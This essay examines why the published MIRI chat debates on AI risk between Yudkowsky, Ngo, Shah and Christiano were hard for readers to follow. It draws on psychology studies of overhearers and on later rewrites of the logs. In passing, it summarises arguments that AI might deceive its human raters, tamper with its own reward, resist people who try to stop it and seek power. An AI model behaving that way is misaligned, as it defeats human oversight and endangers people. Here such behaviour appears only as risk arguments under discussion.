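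The strongest statement of this kind comes near the end of Shah and Yudkowsky's log. Yudkowsky calls it the "critical insight" that any consistent story about how an AI works inside will make you less optimistic than freely combining the properties you want it to have. He compares optimists to alchemists who hope for a single metal with the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and flesh's ability to heal itself. He worries that people can learn this only through a kind of life experience that is very hard to get.

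Shah said he didn't understand why it should be true of every consistent story. When he asked why an AI would have bad goals, he often got an account of what an AI with bad goals would do, which is circular. He then listed four arguments he did understand, without endorsing them, and asked if they were the ones Yudkowsky had in mind. One was that human feedback will contain errors, and another was that humans don't pursue the "goal" for which evolution selected them.

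The conversation stopped there in November. In February 2022, Yudkowsky wrote a reply because he was unhappy that the series would end on an unanswered question. He argued that training a system hard on one goal gives it inner aims that merely coincide with that goal during training. He compared this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced people who built Moon rockets without caring about their fitness. He also argued that an AI that learned exactly what produces its human ratings would learn that deceiving the raters works.

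These are fuller versions of two arguments on Shah's list. Readers didn't need unusual life experience to follow them, and Shah had already stated each in one line. There is still no explanation of why they should make disaster nearly certain. The reply contains no defence of the more general insight about consistent stories, though a commenter in the closing thread thought it was a sound engineering principle, with the small correction that a consistent story might be equally optimistic.

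### Why it did not get across

Yudkowsky offered an explanation for failures like these in his 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. He argued that people evolved in small groups where everyone had much the same background knowledge, so they expect a listener to be only a step or two from their conclusion. Someone whose conclusion is many steps away sounds obscure or mad unless he starts from what the audience already accepts. *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008) warns that the objection people give is often not the one that keeps them unconvinced, and lists long inferential distances and hard-to-verbalise intuitions as separate reasons why careful people go on disagreeing.

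The first log supports the idea that readers needed a lot of background. Yudkowsky says that to see why corrigibility is "unnatural", people need to try designing an AI that lets you switch it off, and watch each design fail. This requires working with expected utility theory. Many of them then decide to build an AI that doesn't use expected utilities, so he first has to teach them why the theory describes capable systems that were never built around it. He had already written an article explaining this, but it hadn't been enough.

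But Ngo and Shah already knew some of Yudkowsky's writing. Ngo recognised the time machine from one of his old stories and posted the link, and Shah had read his essays on rockets and security. Shah could also say where he disagreed. He usually accepted that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but not that without a solution "we're near-certainly dead". Yudkowsky could answer that reading is no substitute for doing the exercises. That may be true, but then he could attribute any remaining disagreement to a lack of practice, and it becomes hard to tell when the explanation is wrong.

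Ngo's diagnosis that he and Yudkowsky had different attitudes to abstraction goes back to 8 September, when he told Yudkowsky that his claims about self-improvement and consequentialism both "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". Yudkowsky supposed that this might be how it feels "from the inside to not get an abstraction". In his closing comments for the last log, Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15 percent of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it is to coordinate. He didn't find the core intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he didn't find them compelling enough to support so much.

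This fits what happened between the two of them better than a missing definition does. It is less convincing as a general account, because each side accused the other of being too abstract. Yudkowsky told Shah that optimists keep their descriptions vague so that an AI can seem powerful in one sentence and safe in the next. Shah replied that he had the same experience with stories of doom, which were vague about how anyone had built the AI and why its goals were bad. Soares's notes also show that the abstraction can be made concrete. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then two apples for four oranges, works against itself, and the claim is that plans succeed to the extent that they avoid this sort of thing.

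A sceptic could say, more bluntly, that readers have no reason to accept an argument nobody can state. Yudkowsky comes close to inviting this objection when he asks himself whether he can explain how he knows that a safe, narrow AI for designing nanomachines won't arrive by default, and answers, "I'm really not sure I can". He argues that people can know things before they can demonstrate them. He compares this to when he was asked in 2008 how he could know that a superintelligence would be able to work out how proteins fold, though he admits that the protein question was easier to call.

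A better defence is that other people could state the argument. Soares did so at length in the first log, though he said he was conveying its shape and not arguing for it. One LessWrong commenter thought Yudkowsky was basically right but "doing a poor job of arguing for the position".

Another commenter there wrote that the argument against safely asking an AI for plans "still isn't reaching me somehow", and asked someone to rephrase it. The reader's objection, much like Shah's with the cars, was that if an AI's competence carries over to questions too hard for us to check, its good behaviour should too. Someone answered that almost any complicated, long-term reward encourages competence, but very few encourage exactly the behaviour we want. The reader thought about people who gain a lot of power and stop behaving as society taught them to, and wrote, "I'm updating toward your view on this."

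## What experiments show about following other people's conversations

The reader who asked for a rephrasing in the comments got one that worked. Someone who only reads the logs can't ask Yudkowsky what he means by a word, and he can't see that they're confused. Psychologists have studied people in this position since at least the early 1980s, mostly with simple puzzles.

### How partners check that they have understood each other

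A speaker who asks a question may still have to make sure the listener understood it. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) give a recorded example in *Grounding in Communication*. A man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, but he stumbles over the last word, and she says "have a car?" She answers "no" only after he says "yeah". They used the two extra turns to establish what he had asked.

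Clark and Brennan call this kind of checking "grounding". Partners check only until both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes". The evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh", or a next remark that fits, such as a sensible answer to a question.

Grounding lets people speak carelessly, because two people can often repair a rough description together with less effort than one of them would need to compose a perfect one. Clark and Brennan quote a speaker who described an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", using a questioning tone to invite the partner to ask for a better description. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) imagine a partner in such an exchange replying, "you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?"

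Ngo did much the same when he asked about less "agentic" AIs and added that the word was underspecified. This was a reasonable way to save time, since Yudkowsky could ask what he meant. But Yudkowsky didn't, and people reading the published conversation had no way to ask.

Readers also needed to understand more than Ngo did. He needed to understand Yudkowsky well enough to choose his next question, while they wanted to know what each man believed and whether he was right. Ngo could carry on when Yudkowsky didn't respond to most of his summary, but a reader trying to write down Yudkowsky's position needed that response.

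Speakers also have a good idea of what their particular listeners know, and they shape their remarks to fit. Clark and Murphy (1982) call this "audience design" in *Audience design in meaning and reference*. A remark that suits one listener may be too short for someone who knows less.

### People who heard every word

In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested how well people follow a conversation they can hear but can't join. One person, the director, told another, the matcher, how to arrange twelve abstract figures. They repeated the task with the same figures over several rounds. Other people heard the whole conversation and tried to arrange the figures too, but couldn't speak.

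The matchers got almost everything right. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the overhearers were about 80 percent accurate in the first round and about 90 percent by the fourth. Another group, who listened to recordings that started at the third round, did worst, at 68 to 73 percent, although they could stop and restart the recording.

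Hearing the same words as the matchers wasn't enough for the overhearers. The usual explanation is grounding, in which the director and matcher keep talking until the matcher has found the right figure, then move on. As Wang and colleagues describe it, an overhearer may find the figure early and have to wait, find it late and fall behind, or never find it at all. The director and matcher don't slow down for the overhearer because they don't know there is a problem.

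The people who started at round three were also at a disadvantage because partners shorten their descriptions over time. Wang and colleagues released transcripts of ten pairs of students who matched pictures of dogs and baskets in 2001. Every pair got every picture right. By the second round they were using about half as many words, and by the third and fourth they had usually settled on a short label for each picture. Someone who joins at that stage hears the label without the discussion that gave it meaning.

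A reader who follows a link into the middle of the series has a similar problem. "Eliezer!consequentialist" is a useful label in Soares's notes because the participants had spent a week finding out that they used "consequentialist" differently. To a reader who missed that week's discussion, it looks like a typing error. But readers can go back to the start of the series, whereas Schober and Clark's latecomers couldn't hear the first two rounds, however often they replayed the recording.

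Not taking part is a disadvantage with concrete objects as well as abstract figures. Clark and Krych (2004) had pairs build Lego models, and the builders made many more errors when their instructions were recorded on tape. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, which covers 60 people's memories of 60 conversations, overhearers recalled significantly less of the content than participants after a brief delay. This is a problem in a log where Cotra had to repeat a question she had asked 45 minutes earlier. Readers can scroll back to the original question, but only if they remember that she asked it.

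Clark later distinguished several kinds of listener, and *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) summarises his scheme. Side-participants belong to the conversation even when nobody is speaking to them. Overhearers have no rights or responsibilities in it. Clark divides them into bystanders, whom the speakers know about, and eavesdroppers, who listen secretly or afterwards.

The spectators on Discord, who could comment during the breaks, were close to being side-participants. Readers of the published logs are harder to classify. They resembled eavesdroppers because they arrived weeks later, but the speakers knew that other people might follow the discussion, and Yudkowsky avoided relying on his unpublished work with Cotra for that reason. Knowing about an audience can help a speaker avoid only the difficulties he foresees.

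### Reading somebody else's chat

Most of these experiments used speech. *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of typed chat, so it is the closest match to the logs. Groups of two to six people had played an online game in which one player typed a description of an abstract figure and the others picked it out of twelve. They played six rounds with the same figures. Boyce and colleagues then showed the transcripts to outsiders and asked them to pick the figure.

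In one experiment, 60 outsiders each read 60 transcripts from different games in mixed order. They chose correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for guessing. They did worse than the original players but still got a lot out of the chats. Boyce and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Clark and a colleague in which pairs tried to hide their meaning from overhearers, who could often work it out anyway.

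Boyce and colleagues next tested whether seeing the whole history helps. They picked ten games in which the players had developed unusual names for the figures, and 196 people each read all 72 transcripts from one game. About half read them in the original order and the rest in a random order. The odds of a correct answer were 2.2 times as high in the original order. If half the people reading in random order would get a description right, about 69 percent of those reading in the original order would.

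Having been a player was a bigger advantage, multiplying the odds by more than four on top of the benefit of seeing everything in order. Boyce and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't exact, because the players and the readers may have put in different amounts of effort. But the readers did worse than the people who had written the text, even though they had all of it and could reread each transcript, which stayed on the screen once they had uncovered it.

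This is a reason to read the logs from the beginning, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the crossed messages of 5 September. The experiment shuffled whole exchanges but kept the messages within each one in order. In the log, the exchanges are mostly in order, but some of the messages within them are not. That could be less harmful than shuffling whole exchanges, because the right message is usually nearby, or more harmful, because an answer can seem to be a reply to something else.

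Boyce and colleagues also found, in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, that outsiders did worse with descriptions unlike the ones other players used. Yudkowsky's private terms should cause the same trouble. "Consequentialism" may be worse than an unusual name, because readers who know the ethical theory may not notice that they have the wrong meaning in mind.

### What typing changes

Crossed messages are normal when people type. Fox Tree and Clark (2013), in *Communicative Effectiveness of Written versus Spoken Feedback*, cite a 1991 study in which groups of three communicated by typing and drawing, and produced 41 percent of their contributions in parallel. About 5 percent of spoken dialogue overlaps. When two people talk at once, they soon become impossible to understand, so one of them stops, but in chat both can finish, which leaves two threads in the text.

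Clark and Brennan listed keyboard conferencing, as it existed in 1991, among the media in which turns can't get out of sequence. That doesn't describe Ngo and Yudkowsky's first session very well. Clark and Brennan's account of e-mail fits it better: any number of other messages can separate a message from its reply, and the recipient has to remember what the reply is about. Ngo and Yudkowsky at least remembered what they had just been typing, while a reader has to work out from the page what each reply is about.

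Typing also makes some forms of grounding harder. A listener can say "okay" at the right point in a spoken explanation, but a typed "okay" is difficult to time and may interrupt the other person. Changing speakers takes more effort too, so people try to do more in each turn. In the logs, Yudkowsky often writes several paragraphs before Ngo's reaction appears. If Ngo has misunderstood the first paragraph, Yudkowsky may have finished the third before he can find out.

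Discord's emoji reactions make it easier to acknowledge a message. A reaction shows the writer that somebody has read the message and, if it is a thumbs-up, roughly agrees with it. Reactions are less useful to a reader who wants to know which of several claims in the message the other person accepted.

Typing can work as well as speech, however. In Fox Tree and Clark's own experiment, a director described figures over a video link to one, two or three matchers, who replied by voice or by text. A single matcher got more cards right when replying by voice, but groups of two or three did just as well by text. Whether they spoke or typed, when one matcher contributed more, all the matchers did better, presumably because the director's replies helped everyone.

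The director always spoke in that experiment, so it doesn't show how well people do when everyone types. It does suggest that more interruptions from the Discord spectators could have helped the others, though they would also have made the log busier. The kind of contribution may matter too. Matchers who typed made more bare requests for clarification, while those who spoke added more new information, such as their own description of the figure. A new description gives the director something to correct, whereas a question like "What do you mean?" only tells him that something is wrong.

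### When it helps to listen in

Conversations are hard for outsiders to follow, but Jean Fox Tree found in 1999 that overhearers did better with dialogue than with monologue. They listened to recordings of people describing abstract figures, either to a partner who could talk freely or to one who had to stay silent. Those who heard the dialogues matched more of the figures correctly.

Robert Kraut and colleagues had found something similar in 1982 with summaries of films. Some listeners could respond freely to the speaker, others could give only brief responses, and the speaker couldn't hear the rest at all. As Fox Tree and Clark report, both the listeners and people who merely overheard gave better retellings when the speaker had received more feedback. The listener who gave the feedback gained more from it than the overhearer did. (The speakers didn't know that the experimenters had cut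 off some of their listeners. The unexplained silence may have thrown them, which would make the one-sided summaries look worse than ordinary monologue.)

One likely reason is that a partner asks some of the questions an overhearer would have asked. Another is that two people tend to describe the same thing differently, and an overhearer who can't follow one description may follow the other. *Overhearing Single and Multiple Perspectives* (Fox Tree and Mayer, 2008) found that overhearers do better with several perspectives than with one.

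Research on teaching has produced similar results. Fox Tree and Clark cite a 2003 study by Driscoll and colleagues in which people who overheard a virtual tutor and student learned more when the material came as a dialogue than when it was closer to a monologue. In a related study published the next year, people who worked with an electronic tutor themselves still did better than people who watched. Observers also learn more from watching students who answer questions and solve problems than from watching passive ones.

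Parts of the logs resemble these lessons, in which the tutor knows the material and the student is trying to learn it. For example, when Soares raised an objection on readers' behalf to Yudkowsky's exercise about hypothetical plans, a reader with the same doubt got an answer without having to ask.

Elsewhere the logs lack what makes an overheard dialogue useful. Ngo repeatedly asked about the "deep problem-solving patterns", but his questions couldn't help readers much because no explanation followed. Much of the time, neither man was a student. Ngo was testing Yudkowsky's view as well as trying to learn it, so readers had to follow both his reasons for asking and the answers.

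The experiments also don't show that a chat log is better than a good article. The people giving the monologues spoke on the spot, with no reaction from a listener and no chance to revise. A writer can show a draft to several readers, find out where they get lost and rewrite those parts, which gives the article some of the benefit of dialogue before publication. A document doesn't get this benefit automatically, as Rice's trouble with Ngo's written case shows.

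### When there is no right answer

In a matching task, there is a correct figure, so if the director and matcher have misunderstood each other, the matcher will sooner or later put down the wrong card. The speakers in the logs had no such check. They could each form a clear idea of what the other had said and continue for a long time before a contradiction turned up, as Yudkowsky and Shah did with "corrigibility".

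Schober and Clark's overhearers were trying to keep up with a matcher who had understood almost everything, whereas readers of the logs were often trying to follow two people who had told each other that they didn't understand. Even a perfectly attentive reader could not have learned from the 14 September conversation exactly what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about, because neither of them knew yet. Readers may even have had an advantage at such moments, because they didn't have to write a reply and could compare what both men had written.

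People are also poor judges of whether others have understood them. In a 2002 experiment by Keysar and Henly, speakers said ambiguous sentences aloud and tried to make the meaning clear by their tone. They overestimated how often their listeners understood. Overhearers who had been told the intended meaning didn't overestimate as much, so knowing the meaning doesn't fully explain the speakers' error. If this holds for writing, a colleague who knows what Yudkowsky meant may be better than Yudkowsky at noticing that a paragraph doesn't convey it.

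Kruger and colleagues found in 2005 that people who received messages also overestimated how well they had understood them. This makes the comments under the logs harder to interpret, because a reader who misunderstood a passage may call it clear and have no reason to complain. The two commenters on Yudkowsky's answer about "agentic" AIs discovered that they had different meanings in mind only because they argued over it.

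The laboratory tasks were easier than the logs in other ways. Most lasted an hour or less. The overhearers could see the same figures as the speakers and needed no special knowledge to describe them, so almost all of the 10 to 20 percentage points they lost in Schober and Clark's experiment came from not taking part. Many readers of the logs also had a long inferential distance to cover, and would have struggled even if they had been in the chat.

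Readers of the logs, however, had as much time as they wanted. They could look up a term, read Christiano's article, or leave a comment and hope for a reply. Rereading helps more when what a reader is missing is somewhere in the text, like Cotra's forgotten question, than when it isn't there, like the unstated conclusion of Ngo's written case.

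## What changed when others rewrote the material

Someone who rewrites a conversation can supply a conclusion that the speakers left out, or at least notice that it is missing. Several people rewrote or summarised parts of the logs in 2022. In January, Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, published a long essay about Ngo and Yudkowsky's first log on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He followed it in April with another long essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Shah, who had debated Yudkowsky the previous November, summarised two of the logs in issue 171 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. After reading Alexander's second essay, an entrant in a distillation competition at UC Berkeley rewrote the larger group's log on forecasting technology.

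These rewrites are rough natural experiments, because they keep many of the arguments and change the form. But each writer changed several things at once, and nobody gave the log to one group of readers and the rewrite to another. The lengths below are estimates:

| Rewrite | Material | Words | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, January | First log (about 30,000 words) | 5,000 | Shared assumptions, then one dispute |
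| Shah, January | First log | 600, plus 300 of opinion | Numbered points with matching replies |
| Shah, January | Takeoff log | 500, plus a short opinion | A list of ideas for each view |
| Alexander, April | Christiano's article, the takeoff debate and comments | 8,000 | By argument, with the live chat near the end |
| Berkeley entry | Forecasting log | 5,000 | By kind of evidence |

At average speed, Alexander's January essay takes about 20 minutes to read and the log it covers takes about two hours.

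### The first log as an essay

The first log begins with greetings and a question from Ngo about which types of AI Yudkowsky has in mind, whereas Alexander starts with three assumptions the two men share: superintelligent AI may arrive soon and suddenly, it could destroy the world, and an AI is likely to go badly wrong unless someone specifically prevents it. Alexander explains the third assumption with a chess program that learns by increasing a number whenever it wins. If the program became powerful enough, changing the number directly might be easier than winning, and anyone who tried to stop it would be an obstacle.

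He then sums up the rest of the debate in one sentence. Ngo thinks there may be an easy way to build a narrow AI that can perform a pivotal act safely, and Yudkowsky thinks there isn't. In the log, nobody states the disagreement this directly until Soares does during the lunch break.

Alexander also changed the vocabulary. He used "tool" for an AI that does one thing well, like a chess program, and "agent" for one that plans and pursues goals, and he told readers which of the speakers' terms correspond to each. He left out the red and blue cars, Soares's laser and the argument about governments monitoring AI projects. But he quoted at length from the exchange about an AI that only plans for hypothetical situations, the explanation that had worked best on Ngo.

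He added his own example to make that exchange easier to follow. GPT-∞ is like GPT-3 except that it predicts text perfectly. Asking it to complete a paper that solves alignment sounds safe, but it could also complete a story about what a malevolent superintelligence would do in our present situation, with every step correct. It must therefore contain an accurate model of such an agent, and connecting that model to its output would turn GPT-∞ into that agent.

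The example is vivid, but it includes a malevolent agent, which Yudkowsky's exercise doesn't need because his point was that the danger lies in the planning itself. Alexander's vocabulary causes a similar problem. He notes that both men use "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like", which at least tells newcomers that they don't mean the ethical theory. But Yudkowsky applies the word to the work itself, whatever does it. Soares's summary in the log, "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition", would puzzle someone who learned the word from Alexander.

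Unlike most readers, Alexander could ask a speaker what he meant. He noticed that the discussion was about concepts and hardly mentioned probabilities, so he asked Yudkowsky about this and got figures that readers of the log did not have. Yudkowsky told him that if a very good pessimist thinks a plan is 99 percent likely to work, it has perhaps a 50 percent chance in real life. If "some loony optimist" gives a plan 60 percent, its real chance is below 1 percent.

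Most early comments on the Astral Codex Ten essay are about AI, and few are about what Yudkowsky and Ngo meant. Several readers argued over whether people could keep a dangerous AI in a box. One proposed welding the box shut and posting guards with orders to shoot anyone who tried to let the AI out. These readers had joined in quickly, but on a point that Alexander thought Ngo mostly conceded. Another commenter gave a good short explanation of Yudkowsky's complaint that people keep patching failed designs: if a chain's metal is too weak for its load, replacing the broken link won't help for long.

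### A debate told as if it happened at once

The takeoff dispute was spread over several blog posts and chat logs, and Alexander said he would summarise it "as if it all happened at once". His section on recursive self-improvement, for example, opens with an argument from a 2013 paper, in which Yudkowsky asks why minds running a million times faster than ours would still take a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. Alexander then writes "Paul answers" and gives a passage from Christiano's 2018 article, which says that AI mediocre at improving itself will come before AI great at it. Yudkowsky then objects, in a comment from 2021, that "before" could mean five days and not five years.

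The rewrite corrects the imbalance that readers had noticed in the takeoff log, because it presents both men's arguments. But it also makes them seem to answer each other more closely than they did. This matters more to readers judging how well the two men listened than to those who want to know the arguments.

Yudkowsky often cites the sudden leap from chimps to humans, and Christiano replies that evolution wasn't trying to make chimps good at technology, so a small change could have a large effect. To illustrate this, Alexander also added a comparison between evolution and a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees its sales jump overnight. AI companies want useful products, so Christiano expects them not to overlook anything so obvious. The Berkeley entrant quoted Alexander's comparison in full.

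Alexander replaced one of Yudkowsky's arguments after he "got a bit confused" by it. Yudkowsky had compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 more on average and grows if it produces 1.001. Alexander substituted a story about Elon Musk improving his own computerised brain, listed the assumptions he thought Yudkowsky was making, and guessed what each debater would say next. He labelled the guesses, but for several paragraphs readers are following a debate he partly imagined.

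He put the live chat near the end and called it "kind of disappointing". The two men spent most of it trying to find out where they disagreed, and he thought they were on their best behaviour, "by which I mean boring". They didn't find the crux of their disagreement, so he couldn't include it in a shorter version.

Alexander reported that Yudkowsky and Christiano found something to bet on about three months later. Yudkowsky gave slightly higher odds than Christiano that an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, before 2025. Alexander had not followed the "many many comment sub-branches" that might have explained how the bet related to takeoff.

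The Berkeley entrant first came across the conversations through this essay and found it "incredibly clear and informative".

### Shah's lists

Shah dropped the conversation format. His summary of the first log sets out Yudkowsky's argument in four steps, then five points from Ngo, then Yudkowsky's replies under the same numbers. Ngo's second point, for example, is about an AI that only states plans, and Yudkowsky's reply to it is also number 2. Ngo's fifth point, about coordinating not to use risky AI, has no reply, and Shah explains that the participants didn't discuss it much. The commenter who had searched the log for answers would have found this layout much easier.

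Shah also explained that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to survive and seek power, a step the speakers in the log mostly take for granted. Yudkowsky mentions this idea in his preface, under the name "Instrumental Convergence", as something he had to argue for "in the old days". Without it, it is unclear to a newcomer why a system with a harmless-sounding goal would kill anyone.

Shah thought Yudkowsky and Christiano were "mostly talking past each other" in the takeoff log, so he left out the parts where they tried to address each other's views. He listed five ideas behind Yudkowsky's view and four behind Christiano's. One of Yudkowsky's is that a machine made of twenty parts may do almost nothing until the last part is in place. One of Christiano's is that poor versions of useful products usually come before good ones.

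The nine ideas seemed "quite compatible" to Shah. He believed all of them to some extent and wasn't sure that either man would strongly reject any of them. He concluded that the two men must disagree about something that neither had yet made explicit.

Shah removed the chat and kept the claims, but his version still didn't contain the disagreement. This is some of the best evidence that the format was only part of the problem. He may have cut some of the disagreement along with the failed replies, but he is an alignment researcher who knew both positions well, so he would probably have recognised it.

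He had a similar complaint about the first log, where he wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on whether AI that isn't scary can do better alignment research, because this seemed to be a major crux. Rice and another reader had picked out much the same question from the log on capability gains.

### The forecasting log in three parts

The Berkeley entrant found the conversations "a bit hard to decipher" and blamed both the unfiltered format and the speakers' tendency to talk past each other. The rewrite addresses the format by sorting the discussion into three kinds of evidence: the history of technology, startups, and differences in people's abilities. The entrant admits that this division is a little artificial. Five people also gave feedback on the piece, so it had some checking that isn't possible in a live chat.

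The entrant added background that the discussion depends on, including a study of technological progress by Katja Grace and her team at AI Impacts, a research group. The team found ten large, well-supported jumps in 38 trends. The entrant warns that this doesn't show how common such jumps are in general, because the team had looked for trends that might contain them.

The rewrite also explains what some of the odder examples are for. In the log, Yudkowsky says that Steve Jobs looked for a successor at Apple with taste like his own and failed to find one, though he could offer almost any amount of money. As the rewrite explains, people are biologically very similar, so you might expect everyone to have a near equal in ability. If even Jobs had none, smooth progress is a less safe assumption elsewhere. Christiano replies that differences between people are the wrong kind of evidence about AI.

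Places where the participants talked past each other were harder to fix. Yudkowsky had described Christiano's view using an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, that successful companies depend on "secrets", important facts that few people know. The entrant couldn't be sure this description was accurate, because Christiano hadn't read much of Thiel and had only a "vibe" of what Thiel meant. Several other disagreements came down to views about the nature of intelligence that were hard to explain.

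One reader called the rewrite "much more digestible than the originals". Another found it accessible but made a mistake in trying to explain when self-improvement would run away. In this reader's example, an AI that makes research 10 percent better raises intelligence from 10 to 11, then to 11.1 and 11.11, so intelligence never explodes. Someone replied that the numbers should probably be 10, 11, 12.1 and 13.31, which grow without limit, and the reader agreed.

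### A short paraphrase and the recordings

The shortest rewrite is in the comments under Ngo and Yudkowsky's first log, where a commenter and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI risk, paraphrased part of the disagreement. Instead of "consequentialist" AI, they wrote of "effective" AI, meaning roughly AI that can steer the future better than humans can. In their version, everyone wants an AI that is effective and corrigible, and the fear is that we will get one that is effective and deceptive. Ngo and Shah are hopeful that the good outcome won't be too hard to reach. The two writers suggested that the crux might be how simple corrigibility is. Their paraphrase is short because it leaves out most of the first log, including pivotal acts.

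Audio versions change only how people receive the words. The $230 bounty was for a version of the Nonlinear Library's recordings with separate voices. The commenter from that podcast estimated that changing the recordings would take one to four hours of tedious work. Barnett's podcast came out more than three years after the logs.

With separate voices, listeners can tell who is speaking, but not which message he is answering. They may find the crossed messages of 5 September even harder to follow than readers do, because they can't look up the page to compare timestamps. Alexander's essay was easier to turn into audio because it already has a single narrator, and the podcast edition of Astral Codex Ten released it on 19 January 2022.

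### Yudkowsky's request to summarisers

Yudkowsky expected many people to learn about the first log through summaries, and he didn't like the early attempts. In the preface to the log, he asked readers not to write that his "main" idea or "primary" argument is such and such. Everybody comes to him with different sticking points, he explained, so what he says depends heavily on whom he is answering. He also offered replacement wordings. For example, a summary that begins "Eliezer's main reply is" should begin "Eliezer replied that" instead, and it should present an argument as one he tried and not as his primary one. The replacements report what a reader saw him do, while the originals guess at what he thinks. (He added that this was not necessarily his main reason for asking.)

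The request grew out of Yudkowsky's corrections to Ngo's summaries. On 10 September, Yudkowsky wrote that he was puzzled by how often Ngo took something he had "happened to say a sentence about" and presented it as the "Key Thing". He suspected that people find this comfortable because it makes the other side look obsessed with an odd idea. Ngo explained that he had emphasised a thought experiment about time travel because Yudkowsky had called a similar story important to his own understanding.

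Even an exact quotation could mislead. Ngo's summary included Yudkowsky's remark that he was "really not sure" he could explain how he knew something, but left out the long explanation he then attempted. Yudkowsky pointed out that this gave a false picture of how hard he would try, and Ngo deleted the remark.

A sentence in Alexander's April essay shows that the worry was justified. Alexander introduces recursive self-improvement by writing, "This is where I think Eliezer most wants to take the discussion." But on 8 September, when Ngo suggested that self-improvement was one of two core intuitions Yudkowsky had long been trying to share, Yudkowsky disagreed. According to the first log, he said that he has a single view of intelligence and argues about whichever parts people resist. He had stressed rapid self-improvement in 2008 because he was arguing with Hanson, and he acknowledged that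 AI had since become much more capable without it. In the takeoff debate, he discussed self-improvement in response to a passage in Christiano's article.

Alexander had some grounds for his guess, since Yudkowsky had referred in the same debate to his own 2013 paper, which discusses self-improvement at length. Alexander also hedged the guess with "I think". But he then found the argument unconvincing, so his readers could easily conclude that the main part of Yudkowsky's case had failed.

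Shah came closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for. He introduced the four steps as Yudkowsky's argument "in this dialogue", and he kept the qualification that safer designs are possible but unlikely to come first. He overstated the argument once, writing that consequentialist reasoning is "the only way" for AI systems to keep doing more impressive things. Yudkowsky had corrected Ngo for a similar claim, saying that "very very little is universally necessary".

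However, following the request strictly would make a summary less useful. Many readers of the logs wanted to know which claims mattered most, and they can't learn that from a list of Yudkowsky's replies. Ngo had the same difficulty. He wrote that if consequentialism wasn't very central for Yudkowsky, he would be interested to hear what role it played.

### An edited book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book making their case to the general public. It presents Yudkowsky's side of the argument without the crossed messages, forgotten questions and timestamps of the logs, though it isn't a rewrite of them and nobody in it fills Ngo's role. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had "reached new heights of unambivalence", so they had at least made their conclusion clear.

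The book also dropped some old jargon. In *jdp reviews IABIED*, the critical reviewer jdp credited it with never using "paperclip" (from a stock example of an AI that turns the world into paperclips) or "mesaoptimizer" (a trained system that has come to pursue goals of its own). Nina Panickssery objected in the comments that the same arguments were still there.

Other reviewers still found the book hard to read. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call about AI but was unfortunately "such a chore to read". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writings but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises the authors don't fully explain. She also said the book wasn't written for people like her, who already know the debates, and that she couldn't guess whether its intended readers would find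 it convincing.

Collier's complaint about premises resembles what readers had said about the logs, but the chat format can't have caused the problem here. Her complaint about coherence is harder to interpret. Writing for newcomers may have forced the authors to leave out steps that a specialist would want, and they had nobody like Ngo to ask for those steps.

Analogies caused trouble again. Under a review of the book in The Argument, a magazine, a commenter called the comparisons between humans and less intelligent things "extremely flawed" because they depend on details that don't carry over to other cases. Another commenter, who had read Yudkowsky for almost 20 years, preferred to send the review to friends who would find Yudkowsky himself off-putting.

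## Editorial choices that could have made the disagreement clearer

MIRI's editors could have made the logs easier to follow, but every improvement would have taken somebody's time. If the extra work had been too much, the speakers might have declined to take part, or the editors might never have finished.

### Why publish raw logs

Most conversations like these are never published. When a reader of the first log asked why nothing similar had happened sooner, someone at MIRI, probably Bensinger, said he wasn't sure why they had never tried publishing chat logs before.

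Chat also helps its participants understand each other quickly. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, an alignment researcher described moving an argument with the user TurnTrout from long forum comments to private messages, and estimated that they reached the same level of shared understanding about five times faster. Fast replies were the main reason, but privacy also helped. The researcher felt expected to justify everything in a public comment, but in the chat only TurnTrout had to understand, so the two needed to explain only the points on which they disagreed.

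They skipped the explanations that an outsider needs. The researcher called that conversation "uniquely bad for onboarding new people", doubted that it would still make sense to its author two months later, and published a distillation of it. Someone else in the discussion regretted that people rarely post such chats, because when chats stay private, others can't ask questions or spot mistakes that both sides are making.

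MIRI's speakers still replied quickly, but they knew that other people would read the conversations, so they probably saved less time than the researcher did. Even so, typing for a few hours takes much less time than writing a joint paper.

A raw log also lets readers check what other people say about it. Without one, readers couldn't have compared Alexander's guess about Yudkowsky's priorities with what Yudkowsky had told Ngo, or worked out that some of Yudkowsky's and Ngo's messages had crossed.

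Whoever wrote MIRI's index page, probably Bensinger, left deeper and more personal summaries to other people, hoping that writing them would help people work out their own views. This is a sensible division of labour, but newcomers can't tell whether an opinionated summary is fair until they know what each side thinks.

Three later publications on AI tried other formats. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi and Abram Demski debated in writing on LessWrong whether AGI is likely within a few years. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), reports on a much more structured project by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), is an essay in which two teams with opposed forecasts jointly explain what they agree on.

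### Before the talk

Each speaker could have written one page stating his conclusion first and then the few claims it depends on. Rice would then have known what Ngo thought, and Yudkowsky later saw the advantage of starting this way.

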